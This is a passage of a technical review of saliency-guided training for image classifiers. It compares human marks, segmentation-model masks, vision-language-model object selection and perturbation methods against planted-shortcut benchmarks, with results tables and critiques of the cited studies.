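|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| ResNet | 0.854 | 0.905 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| Xception | 0.852 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.950 |
| Inception | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.947 |

Students did better than networks trained on the original hand marks, but little of the improvement came from human marks. The new images alone gave a higher average than the hand-marked ones, perhaps because half of them showed real irises, versus about a quarter of the original set. Maps from a teacher trained without human marks added 1.7 points on average. Human marks added only another 0.5, less than the usual variation between runs.

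Human marks mattered more for detecting computer-generated faces, where Crum and colleagues had 1,821 marked images and about six times as many unmarked ones. Teachers trained with human marks raised the students' AUC by 3 to 10 points for three kinds of network and lowered it by 3 points for the fourth.

Crum and colleagues also trained teachers on smaller sets of marked irises. With 100 marked images, a DenseNet student reached 0.905, below the 0.917 of a network trained on the new images with no marks. With 382, it reached 0.940. Each figure comes from a single run, and the teacher had fewer images as well as fewer marks. A student whose teacher had all 765 images and no marks reached 0.944, so the shortage of images may have mattered more than the shortage of marks.

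*Grains of Saliency* tried a more direct approach, training a network to predict the human map for any image. Classifiers trained with the network's maps on a second set of 764 images had an average AUC of 0.942 to 0.960, compared with 0.887 to 0.910 for those trained with real human marks on the original images. The second set seems to be the one from the teacher experiment, where the same three kinds of classifier averaged 0.909 without marks. If so, the new images account for about 2 points of the gain over unguided training, and the generated maps for another 3 to 5.

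Crum and colleagues suggest that the generated maps include useful regions that the human annotators had not marked. If so, the maps would partly make up for missing marks, but Crum and colleagues did not compare them with a more complete set of human marks. Dowling and colleagues propose using Crum and Czajka's *MENTOR* (2025) or a similar method to generate gaze-like maps for large numbers of images.

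## Masks from segmentation models in place of people

The networks that generated marks for irises had first learned from hand-marked examples. A general segmentation model could remove the need for those examples. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, outlines objects in almost any photograph with no training on the user's own images. But SAM has no information about the classifier's task, so in a photograph of dogs on a lawn, it can outline the lawn as readily as the dogs.

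Hong and colleagues used SAM to draw masks for ordinary photographs and found that many were irrelevant, fragmented or nearly empty. In a photograph of dogs on a lawn, an irrelevant mask might cover only the lawn, and a fragmented one might cover scattered pieces of a dog. When a mask is nearly empty, a loss that penalises saliency on unmarked pixels pushes saliency down almost everywhere.

To test SAM's masks, Hong and colleagues blurred everything outside each mask and gave the images to an ordinary trained classifier. Compared with the original images, its accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0% on one photo collection, VOC2007, and from 80.8% to 75.1% on another, LabelMe, so SAM's masks had left out evidence that the classifier used. With masks from their own method, ALIGN, accuracy was 85.9% and 81.1%. A mask of the whole image would also have preserved accuracy, so this test doesn't show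 that ALIGN's masks fit the objects well. When four volunteers compared the two kinds of mask, they chose ALIGN's 149 times and SAM's 115 times, with the rest tied.

### How ALIGN learns its masks

ALIGN trains a small network, the masker, alongside the classifier. The classifier first trains alone for 200 steps. Training then alternates between the two for another 100 steps, with one held fixed while the other is updated.

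The masker produces a mask $M$ with values from 0 to 1. If $f_y$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label, the masker minimises

$$\big(f_y(x\odot M) - f_y(x\odot(1-M)) - 1\big)^2 + 10\,\|M\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}$$

The first term is small when the kept part of the image gives high confidence and the rest gives low confidence. The second is a sparsity term that favours small masks, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels.

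The classifier minimises its usual loss plus a cross-entropy between its Grad-CAM map and the mask, with a guidance strength of 0.1 or 0.2. Another loss term uses blended pairs of images from the same class and trains the map of each blend to match the blend of the two images' maps.

This procedure uses no human marks, so the classifier's confidence determines which regions count as relevant. The table gives an example with invented confidences. It leaves out the smoothness term and averages the sparsity term over pixels, because with a sum, an almost empty mask would be best for every image. The first classifier recognises dogs properly, while the second relies on a photographer's logo that appears in most of the dog photographs.

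| Classifier | Mask | Share of image | Confidence from kept part | Confidence from the rest | Masker's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the dog | Whole dog | 30% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 3.06 |
| Uses the dog | Head only | 10% | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| Uses the dog | Empty | 0% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 3.06 |
| Uses the logo | Whole dog | 30% | 0.35 | 0.90 | 5.40 |
| Uses the logo | Logo | 2% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

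For the first classifier, a mask of the head scores better than a mask of the whole dog because of the sparsity term, and the alignment loss then reduces saliency on the body. For the second, the best mask covers the logo, so training moves saliency towards the logo and away from the dog, which reinforces the shortcut. The 200 steps without masks are meant to make the classifier reliable before the masker uses it, but the classifier can also learn the shortcut during those steps.

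The masker's design is another limitation. It has two layers with 3 by 3 filters and a final layer with a 1 by 1 filter. Unless these layers also shrink the image, which Hong and colleagues don't mention, each mask value depends on a patch of only 5 by 5 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. Such a network can pick out colours and textures that go with a label, but it can't recognise a dog's shape.

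### Segment Anything masks against no masks

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN on two benchmarks. VLCS combines four photo collections with the same five classes, and Terra Incognita has pictures of wild animals from cameras at four fixed locations. They also trained versions of ALIGN with no masks, with SAM masks, and with each pixel's brightness as its mask value. The table gives percent accuracy on new images from the same collection or location as the training images.

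| Images | Ordinary training | ALIGN without masks | SAM masks | Brightness as mask | Full ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.35 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.80 | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.73 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
| SUN09 | 80.87 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.89 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 76.35 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 |
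| Location 46 | 72.69 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 |
| Location 100 | 88.47 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 |

Hong and colleagues' accuracy figures mostly contradict their claim that SAM and brightness masks both improve on training without masks. SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four VLCS collections and at two of the four camera locations. They raised AUC on VOC2007 and at three locations but lowered it on the other four sets.

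Brightness masks gave higher accuracy than SAM masks on six of the eight sets, and on VOC2007 their accuracy was within 0.01 points of full ALIGN's. Brightness has little to do with where an object is, so some of the benefit of guidance here may come from constraining the map, whatever the mask contains.

Full ALIGN was more accurate than all six competing methods on six of the eight sets. The exceptions were LabelMe, where it was about half a point below ordinary training, and location 43, where it was almost four points below. Hong and colleagues suggest that the masks sometimes leave out relevant features, which by their Lemma 4 can raise the error on familiar images. They don't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret. The scores without masks are also all identical to those of DRE, a competing method, so Hong and colleagues apparently used one set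 of results for both.

### New collections and new cameras

Training ALIGN on one collection and testing it on another is a better test of whether it avoids background shortcuts. On VLCS, it had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 such transfers. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the transfer where ALIGN had its largest lead over ordinary training and for the four where another method did better.

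| Training images | Test images | Ordinary training | ALIGN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | Caltech101 | 90.0 | 96.6 | 91.9 |
| VOC2007 | LabelMe | 59.4 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| Caltech101 | VOC2007 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 53.1 |
| SUN09 | VOC2007 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 66.8 |
| SUN09 | Caltech101 | 73.4 | 65.8 | 83.2 |

In all four transfers where ALIGN lost to the best competitor, it also did worse than ordinary training. Averaged over all 12 transfers, its accuracy was 65.9%, compared with 64.6% for ordinary training.

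The camera locations are a harder test because each fixed camera shows the same background in every picture. ALIGN was the most accurate method in only 1 of 12 transfers and did worse than ordinary training in 6. Trained at location 43 and tested at location 100, it reached 29.5%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary training. Its average accuracy was 31.8%, against 31.1% for ordinary training and 34.5% for SGDrop, a method that discourages networks from relying too heavily on their most salient features. ALIGN did better on AUC, with the highest score in 6 of the 12 transfers. These results, which are in the appendix, don't support the paper's claim that ALIGN consistently outperforms the other methods on unfamiliar images.

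### Naming what to segment

Newer segmentation models accept a description of what to find, so Hong and colleagues' results don't rule out segmentation models in general. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, used SAM 3, which segments whatever a short phrase such as "dog on the left" describes. They took the phrases from image captions and reference answers, merged all the regions found for each phrase, and discarded masks that covered more than 60% of the image. They fine-tuned models that answer questions about pictures, using a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the share of attention inside the mask. Like the Energy loss, it tolerates masks that are somewhat too large. Scores rose by about 3% on average, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered most of them.

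A prompt can also name parts of an object. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses a language model to list features of each class, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a text-prompted version of SAM to find them, discarding features that SAM rarely finds. With 1,500 training images and no human marks, the method improved accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and masks of parts worked better than masks of whole objects.

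The loss penalises all saliency outside the named parts, so a part that the segmenter misses still counts as background. The list of parts can also include surroundings, such as water for a duck, and Waterbirds-100 was built to expose this kind of shortcut. Elisha and colleagues warn that without a loss to preserve the model's predictions, the maps match the masks closely but accuracy drops severely.

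Masks from an outside model at least avoid ALIGN's circularity, because they don't depend on what the classifier already uses. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), a knee X-ray classifier had learned to rely on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, helped produce masks to correct the classifier.

### Objects chosen by a vision-language model

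Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, applied the same idea to networks that learn to drive or control a robot by copying an expert. Which objects matter then changes from moment to moment. A pedestrian on the road should affect the driving, for example, but one on the pavement usually shouldn't. Their method works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model looks at 25 frames from a recording, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear.
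2. A detector draws boxes around those objects in every frame.
3. Each time the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model picks the ones that matter for the expert's next action. If it notices that the detector has missed something important, the detector runs again with a longer list.
4. The saliency target has a blurred spot at the centre of each chosen box, plus fainter and wider spots from the four previous frames.

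Training penalises activity in the network's feature maps outside the spots. In a driving simulator, this raised the average driving score from 47.8 to 62.4 on familiar routes and from 12.2 to 30.2 on new ones. The method also scored about 2 points higher than the best method trained on human gaze, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of its own scores.

Most of the gain depended on the spots from previous frames. Without them, the scores were only 49.8 and 16.0. Gong and colleagues explain that earlier frames make up for objects the detector misses in the current one. The older spots also enlarge the unpenalized area, which may itself help.

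On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 for plain copying. But the detector couldn't find the robot's gripper, and the penalty would have treated the gripper as background, so Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a second detector for it. Fine-tuning a detector normally requires labelled examples, so some tasks may still need a little human labelling.

### Accurate masks, similar accuracy

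If faulty masks are the main problem, accurate ones should help much more. Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CAMAL* with the segmentation masks supplied with the datasets. They describe these masks as trustworthy because people have usually checked them. They criticise earlier methods for relying on the image-and-caption network CLIP to find the relevant regions. One such method, *Learning to Look* (2025), takes its target maps from a CLIP-based model prompted with phrases such as "a photo of a digit". Hundal and colleagues inspected regions derived from CLIP and found that some were fragmented and others lay on the background.

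Their loss subtracts the average saliency inside the mask from the average outside it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} (1-M_{ij})\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (1-M_{ij})} - \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}}$$

This is the L1 distance, averaged separately inside and outside the mask, minus 1. A small object therefore counts as much as a large background, and the loss is lowest when the map fills the whole mask.

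Hundal and colleagues trained six kinds of network on breast ultrasound scans, photographs of pets and photographs of flowers, using ten splits of each dataset. The table shows their results as percentages, averaged over the six networks.

| Images | Map IoU, no guidance | Map IoU, CLIP regions | Map IoU, CAMAL | Accuracy, no guidance | Accuracy, CLIP regions | Accuracy, CAMAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
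| Ultrasound | 7.6 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 80.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 |
| Pets | 7.9 | 4.0 | 72.8 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| Flowers | 5.6 | 9.8 | 73.0 | 93.6 | 94.7 | 95.2 |

CAMAL greatly improved the maps, but the IoU measure is biased towards it. IoU counted only cells with a saliency above 0.7, and CAMAL's loss produces many more of these because it rewards filling the mask.

Guidance raised accuracy by about 3 points on average. The largest gains were for networks that had done badly without it, such as ConvNeXt on ultrasound, which went from 71.9% to 83.8%. MaxViT, the most accurate unguided network on all three datasets, changed by +0.6, +0.1 and −0.4 points.

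CLIP regions gave more than half of the average gain in accuracy, even though the resulting maps barely overlapped the objects. CAMAL was more accurate than CLIP guidance in 9 of 18 comparisons, tied in one and less accurate in 8. Its average lead of 1.1 points came entirely from two of the six networks. Hundal and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of guidance may be better maps rather than better predictions. As with the brightness masks, the gain in accuracy seems to depend only partly on marking the right region. Dowling and colleagues found that training networks on software-drawn outlines of the iris slightly raised the average error.

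Hundal and colleagues also tested whether the maps reflect what the networks use. They deleted pixels in order of saliency and measured how quickly confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve was 13.6% smaller with CAMAL than without guidance. When they restored pixels to a blank image in the same order, the area was 6.4% larger with CAMAL. Both results favour CAMAL, but the differences are far smaller than the gains in IoU.

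In four tasks from the video game *Doom*, CAMAL again improved the maps, but the increase in average score was not statistically significant. Hundal and colleagues suggest SAM 3 as a cheap source of masks for other datasets, but they didn't test CAMAL with model-generated masks.

### Images with no mask at all

Another way to deal with missing masks is to skip the explanation loss for images without them. Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) did this with images of glass bottles in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*. They had 209 images of good bottles, 63 of defective bottles with human masks, and 60 synthetic images of defects, generated by a diffusion model, without masks.

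The loss pulls the map towards the mask on the 63 real defects and lowers saliency everywhere on good bottles. On the synthetic pictures, only the classification loss applies. The researchers emphasise that only 19% of the 332 images had masks, but good bottles have no defect to mark, so the location of the defect was unknown in only 60 images.

They trained four kinds of convolutional network with and without guidance, five times each. The table shows how well the maps separated defective pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

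| Network | Real images only | *p* | With synthetic images | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.552 → 0.582 | 0.051 | 0.531 → 0.627 | 0.005 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.563 → 0.585 | 0.020 | 0.562 → 0.588 | 0.238 |
| ResNet50 | 0.464 → 0.550 | 0.008 | 0.454 → 0.509 | 0.023 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.680 → 0.645 | 0.656 | 0.629 → 0.503 | 0.217 |

Four of the eight comparisons show a significant improvement at the 0.05 level. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, only the improvement for EfficientNetB0 with synthetic images remains significant. Even in that case, the guided maps were not much better than chance.

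These maps average the last layer's activity over all its channels, and the explanation loss trains this same average. When the researchers used Grad-CAM instead, guidance made a significant difference only for ResNet50. Classification did not change significantly for any network, although ResNet50's AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.774 on real images. EfficientNetB0 improved most when the training set included the synthetic images, so leaving them out of the explanation loss did not prevent guidance from working. The study did not test treating the synthetic images as defect-free or giving them masks drawn by a model, so it doesn't show whether leaving them out was the best choice.

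PatchCore located defects far better than any of these classifiers, scoring 0.983 without using any masks in training. It stores features from pictures of good bottles and flags any patch that looks unlike them.

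## Whether a better map means a changed model: tests with planted shortcuts

CAMAL raised the overlap between maps and objects by 30 points or more, but accuracy by only about 3. A loss on the map might therefore change mainly the map, while the network keeps using much the same evidence. This is hard to check on ordinary photographs because nobody knows exactly which features a network uses in them. Researchers instead plant a shortcut that predicts the label in the training images, then make it random or misleading in the test images, as in Waterbirds-100.

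Dembinsky and colleagues compared several kinds of guidance on several kinds of planted shortcut. They measured separately what the networks relied on and what the maps showed.

### Clothes with a patch, a background or a tint

Each image in their benchmark shows one of ten kinds of clothing item, such as a shirt or a boot, pasted at a random place, size and angle onto a small photograph. The network has to name the item. The researchers added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the upper-left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, where chance would be 10%. In one test set the shortcut matched the item as often as in training, and in another it was random.

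They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer. To the classification loss they added one of four others:

- **Foreground training** adds a copy of each image in which a plain average colour replaces everything except the item. The network must still give the right label.
- **Item removal** adds a copy with a disc covering the item. The network must give all ten labels equal probability.
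- **The outside penalty** acts on the input gradient outside the item, after rescaling the map.
- **Alignment** rewards similarity between the gradient map and the mask.

The first two losses use the mask to edit the images, and the last two use it to constrain the map. The masks are essentially exact because the researchers made them from the clothing pictures before pasting, so the benchmark doesn't test coarse or incomplete annotation.

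On the test images with random shortcuts, editing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while constraining the map raised it by at most 1.6. But constraining the map raised the share of saliency on the item by up to 14 points on average, and foreground training had a smaller effect.

Foreground training helped most with the patch and with strongly correlated backgrounds, both of which it removes from the edited copy. It helped less with the tint, because the item itself is tinted. No loss helped noticeably when there was no shortcut. Some guided networks did worse on test images with the original correlation, as expected if they used the shortcut less.

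For each loss, Dembinsky and colleagues report the guidance strength that gave the highest accuracy on images with random shortcuts. Choosing the best of five strengths makes every method look better than it is, so a gain of 1.6 points may be partly luck. Someone with no images free of the shortcut couldn't choose a strength this way. The strengths also went no higher than 1, although the outside penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. A stronger penalty might have changed the networks more, but the maps had already stopped improving at low strengths.

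How much the maps improved also depended on how the researchers computed them. Training used the input gradient, and maps from two related gradient methods also improved. Maps from three methods that alter parts of the image and record the network's response, including LIME, showed smaller and less consistent improvements. These three methods test the network's behaviour more directly, so their weaker results suggest that the behaviour changed less than the gradient maps did.

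### Showing only the item or only the shortcut

To measure reliance more directly, Dembinsky and colleagues showed each network the item on a plain background, then the shortcut without the item. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives the foreground preference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{item}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

Without guidance, the ResNet18 trained with patches was more accurate on the patch alone than on the item alone at all three correlation strengths. Foreground training shifted relative accuracy towards the item more reliably than any other single loss, mainly with patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. Item removal sometimes lowered accuracy on both kinds of image, so it is hard to say that it improved the model's use of the item.

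This test favours foreground training, because the edited copies used in that training are made in the same way as the item-only test images. A network could get better at recognising items on plain backgrounds without changing how it handles complete images. Accuracy on complete images with random shortcuts avoids this problem and supports the same conclusion.

### Fidelity can fall when the network improves

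The researchers measured fidelity by deleting pixels in two orders, from the most salient to the least and the reverse. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the network still gives its original prediction after $i$ steps of the first order, and 0 if not. $L_i$ is the same for the second order. With $n$ steps, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3\,(L_i-M_i)$$

A faithful map should identify pixels whose removal changes the prediction quickly, so early steps count most.

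Fidelity followed no clear pattern. The two map losses raised it for some gradient maps, while foreground training often lowered it for ResNet18. With backgrounds that matched the item 95% of the time, foreground training improved accuracy and foreground preference but lowered fidelity for all six kinds of map. Combining all four losses on images with 95% patches improved accuracy, foreground preference and agreement with the masks, but again lowered fidelity. The researchers suggest that training shifted the maps towards the item more than it shifted the network.

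The score may also have fallen because a clothing item is larger than a patch. Suppose an image has four equal parts and the evaluator deletes one at a time. The table compares a network that uses only the patch with one that uses two parts of a shirt, either of which is enough to make the prediction.

| What the network uses | What the map ranks first | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Patch | 1.55 |
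| Patch | Everything except the patch | −1.55 |
| Two parts of the shirt | The same two parts | 0.55 |

The map in the last row is exactly right, but its score is a third of that in the first row because deleting one part of the shirt doesn't change the prediction. A network that switches from relying on a small patch to relying on a whole shirt can therefore get a lower fidelity score even if its maps are just as accurate. The first row also shows that a map can have high fidelity when the network relies on a shortcut, so high fidelity doesn't guarantee that the network has good reasons for its predictions.

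### Earlier cases where maps and accuracy diverged

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had found similar mismatches in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks on two chest X-ray tasks with a planted bias. In the enlarged-heart task, 90% of the sick patients in the training images came from one collection of X-rays, and 90% of those in the test images came from another. The mask was a circle that excluded the image's edges. In the pneumonia task, the angle of the X-ray predicted the disease in the training images, and the relationship reversed in the test images. The masks were boxes drawn by radiologists.

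The table gives AUC, where 0.5 is chance, and IoU for input-gradient maps. One method trained the network only on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Another also used the complete images and trained the network to produce the same internal features for the complete and shuffled versions. GradMask takes the difference between the network's two outputs and penalises its gradient with respect to pixels outside the mask.

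| Training | Heart AUC | Heart IoU | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia IoU | Pneumonia AUC, no planted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Matched features | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Penalty from Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

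On the heart images, shuffling gave the highest AUC but did not improve the maps. On the pneumonia images, matched features gave the highest AUC, but the maps were no better than the unguided network's. GradMask gave the best maps there, though its AUC was at chance. Viviano and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation.

On pneumonia, GradMask greatly reduced the network's use of the shortcut, even though the resulting AUC of 0.49 is no better than chance. The unguided network's AUC was 0.20, which means it was systematically wrong because it followed the X-ray angle. The angle also changes the image inside the boxes, and a penalty outside them can't remove that part of the shortcut.

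The four losses in the clothing benchmark come from *VISFIS*, in which Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained models to answer questions about images. In their main test, the images showed simple coloured shapes, and the usual answers to each type of question differed between the training set and one of the test sets. Agreement here is the rank correlation between human and model importance scores, multiplied by 100.

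| Loss | Accuracy, usual answers | Accuracy, shifted answers | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Foreground training | 71.9% | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Removal of the marked objects | 71.3% | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| Outside penalty | 71.4% | 38.9% | 28.6 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 37.2 |
| All four | 72.8% | 43.8% | 22.7 |

The combination was the most accurate, although its maps agreed less with human marks than the unguided model's maps did. Its accuracy on shifted answers fell to 33.3% when random marks replaced the human ones, so the improvement depended on the content of the marks. Alignment was the best single loss here, unlike in the clothing benchmark. The two settings are very different, since these models used features of detected objects instead of pixels, and the shift was in the wording of questions rather than in a patch or background.

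Ying and colleagues also looked at individual answers. When the map was faithful, answers were right about 90% of the time where it agreed best with the human marks and about 12.5% where it agreed worst. When the map was unfaithful, agreement had almost no relationship with accuracy. But their measures of whether a model used the right evidence didn't help predict which models would do well on shifted answers. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted answers, and adding those measures lowered the correlation to 0.85.

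Digits with grey squares in the corner show more clearly that one kind of map can change without the others changing as much. In Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, the input-gradient penalty removed the square completely from input-gradient maps. Grad-CAM maps still highlighted 13% of the square, down from 39%, and LIME maps highlighted 32%, down from 60%. Friedrich and colleagues took this as a sign that the network still used the square. But its accuracy on digits with random squares was 98.8%, the same as for a network trained without any squares, so the remaining highlights probably have more to do with how Grad-CAM and LIME work than with what the network uses.

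An earlier comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* by Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), included HINT, which rewards saliency on the object. On digits, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, though its Grad-CAM maps highlighted more of the planted square. On clothing pictures with the same squares, the maps highlighted less of the square, but accuracy didn't improve. The input-gradient penalty restored full accuracy on both datasets, and adding edited images nearly did. Constraining a map can evidently work very well when the shortcut is small and the mask marks it exactly.

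### A small gradient at the wrong place

Part of the explanation is that an input gradient measures the model's response to a tiny change, but a shortcut usually changes by a large amount. Suppose a patch has shade $u=-1$ in every training image of one class and $u=1$ in every training image of the other, and the model adds $\tanh(ku)$ to the score. The gradient penalty applies only at these two shades.

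| $k$ | Slope at $u=\pm1$ | Change in score when the patch goes from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 0.0009 | 2.00 |

Training should bring $k$ to zero, but raising $k$ also lowers the penalty. At $k=5$ the squared slope is less than a millionth, so the patch is almost absent from the gradient map. Swapping the patch still changes the score by nearly the largest possible amount.

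Rescaling the map gives the network another way to lower the penalty without changing how it responds to the patch. If the gradient on the patch stays at 1 while the gradient on the shirt rises from 1 to 9, the patch's share of the saliency falls from 50% to 10%. The outside penalty in the clothing benchmark used rescaled maps, which may be one reason it improved the maps more than the accuracy.

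Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the first problem in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, using a small network with two input features, one of them irrelevant. The gradient penalty made the boundary between the classes independent of the irrelevant feature near every training point, but the boundary still curved between those points. Only strong weight decay, which also weakens useful features, straightened it. They also give a theorem for the same effect in a simpler kind of model, with a lower bound on how much the output changes. As printed, the bound can't hold for all data, because reversing the sign of every label also reverses the sign of the change. The example with the patch doesn't depend on this bound.

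### Training on altered irrelevant pixels

Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant region during training and requiring the network to keep its answer. With $R$ equal to 1 at irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, they add

$$\alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa} \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot R),\,y\big)$$

where κ is the largest change allowed at any pixel and α is the weight of the term. Nobody can usually find the exact maximum for a deep network. One version searches for a harmful change in several gradient steps, another computes an upper bound on the damage, and the simplest averages over random noise.

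The change has to be large enough to expose the network's reliance on the patch. With $k=5$, a change of 0.5 lowers the patch's contribution only from 1.00 to 0.99, so training does little to discourage that reliance. A change of 2 is large enough because it turns one shade into the other.

Random noise is a poor substitute for a search when the shortcut covers many pixels, because independent noise cancels out across them. Heo and colleagues show this for a linear model with $D$ irrelevant pixels, each equal to the label, and one relevant feature equal to the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise, the relevant feature has weight $K/(K+D)$. If $K=10$, the weight is 0.91 with one irrelevant pixel and 0.10 with 90.

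They tested the methods on digits next to a coloured area that filled half the image, on plant leaves with a misleading background, and on skin lesions with coloured patches beside some of the harmless lesions. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group.

| Images | No guidance | Gradient penalty | Search for harmful changes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10.5 | 46.2 | 51.4 | 95.8 |
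| Plants | 54.8 | 68.2 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Skin lesions | 55.9 | 60.2 | 64.4 | 67.5 |

Searching for harmful changes beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets. Adding the penalty to the search nearly doubled the score on digits, where the irrelevant area was largest. The plant test favours all these methods, because the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with a constant colour. Guidance lowered accuracy on cancerous skin lesions from 79.6% to 63.2% with the gradient penalty and to 70.4% with both methods, but raised it on harmless lesions without a patch.

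Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to the worst point in a range of altered images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|R\odot\nabla_x f(x+R\odot\xi)\big\|$$

If the slope along the irrelevant pixels is at most δ throughout the range, then moving a distance $r$ within that range changes the output by at most $\delta r$. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser bound with an extra term. They wrongly assume that a limit on the slope also limits how fast the slope changes, but the simpler bound holds without that assumption. Neither bound covers changes outside the range. With $k=10$, the slope of the patch's contribution stays below 0.002 within 0.5 of each training shade but reaches 10 halfway between them.

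They also offer three versions, based on random samples, a gradient search and a guaranteed upper bound. As written, all three measure only how much the gradient changes across the range. That change is zero for a linear model, however much the model uses the shortcut. The code presumably penalises the gradient itself too.

The next table gives their worst-group accuracy, in percent, on the digits with grey squares, skin images with an added coloured patch, and plants. The third column shows results for the gradient penalty combined with an upper bound from Heo and colleagues.

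| Images | No guidance | Gradient penalty | Heo and colleagues | Ghitu and colleagues, search | Ghitu and colleagues, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Plants | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The upper bound gave the best results but works only for small networks, and its accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers changed. The search also worked with a pretrained ResNet-18 on ordinary photographs. It kept accuracy at 99.1% and made the network less sensitive to noise in the irrelevant region than in the relevant one. The ordinary gradient penalty lowered accuracy to 95.5% in the same setting.

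Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay as they removed masks from the digits. When they kept weight decay fixed, the number of masks made almost no difference to the older methods. Some of the benefit that researchers have credited to masks may therefore come from weight decay.

### Editing images when the mask is incomplete

All these methods depend on the mask, and an incomplete one affects each edit differently. In the two-part example, each part of the image gives an equally noisy reading of the label and the annotator marks only part 1. Foreground training sets $x_2$ to zero in the edited copy, which adds

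$$\lambda E[(y-w_1x_1)^2] = \lambda\big[(1-w_1)^2+w_1^2\big]$$

This term doesn't contain $w_2$, so training on the edited copy doesn't directly reduce the model's use of part 2. The original image still shows part 2, and minimising the loss on that image over $w_2$ gives $w_2=(1-w_1)/2$. As λ grows, $w_1$ rises from one third towards one half, and $w_2$ falls from one third towards one quarter.

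Removing the marked part has a different effect. The copy then shows only part 2, and the model should predict 0, meaning no opinion. The added loss is

$$\lambda E[(w_2x_2)^2] = 2\lambda w_2^2$$

which is the outside penalty at twice the strength. If part 2 is a missed flower, the model learns that a flower is no evidence of wild nature. Replacing the unmarked part with one from another photograph, while keeping the label, also pushes $w_2$ towards zero.

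The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, where part 2 is useful, and on images where it is a shortcut that reverses.

| Edited copy | λ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Accuracy | Accuracy if part 2 reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| Unmarked part blank | 1 | 0.429 | 0.286 | 91.7% | 60.9% |
| Unmarked part blank | limit | 0.500 | 0.250 | 91.0% | 67.3% |
| Marked part blank | 1 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 89.7% | 73.6% |
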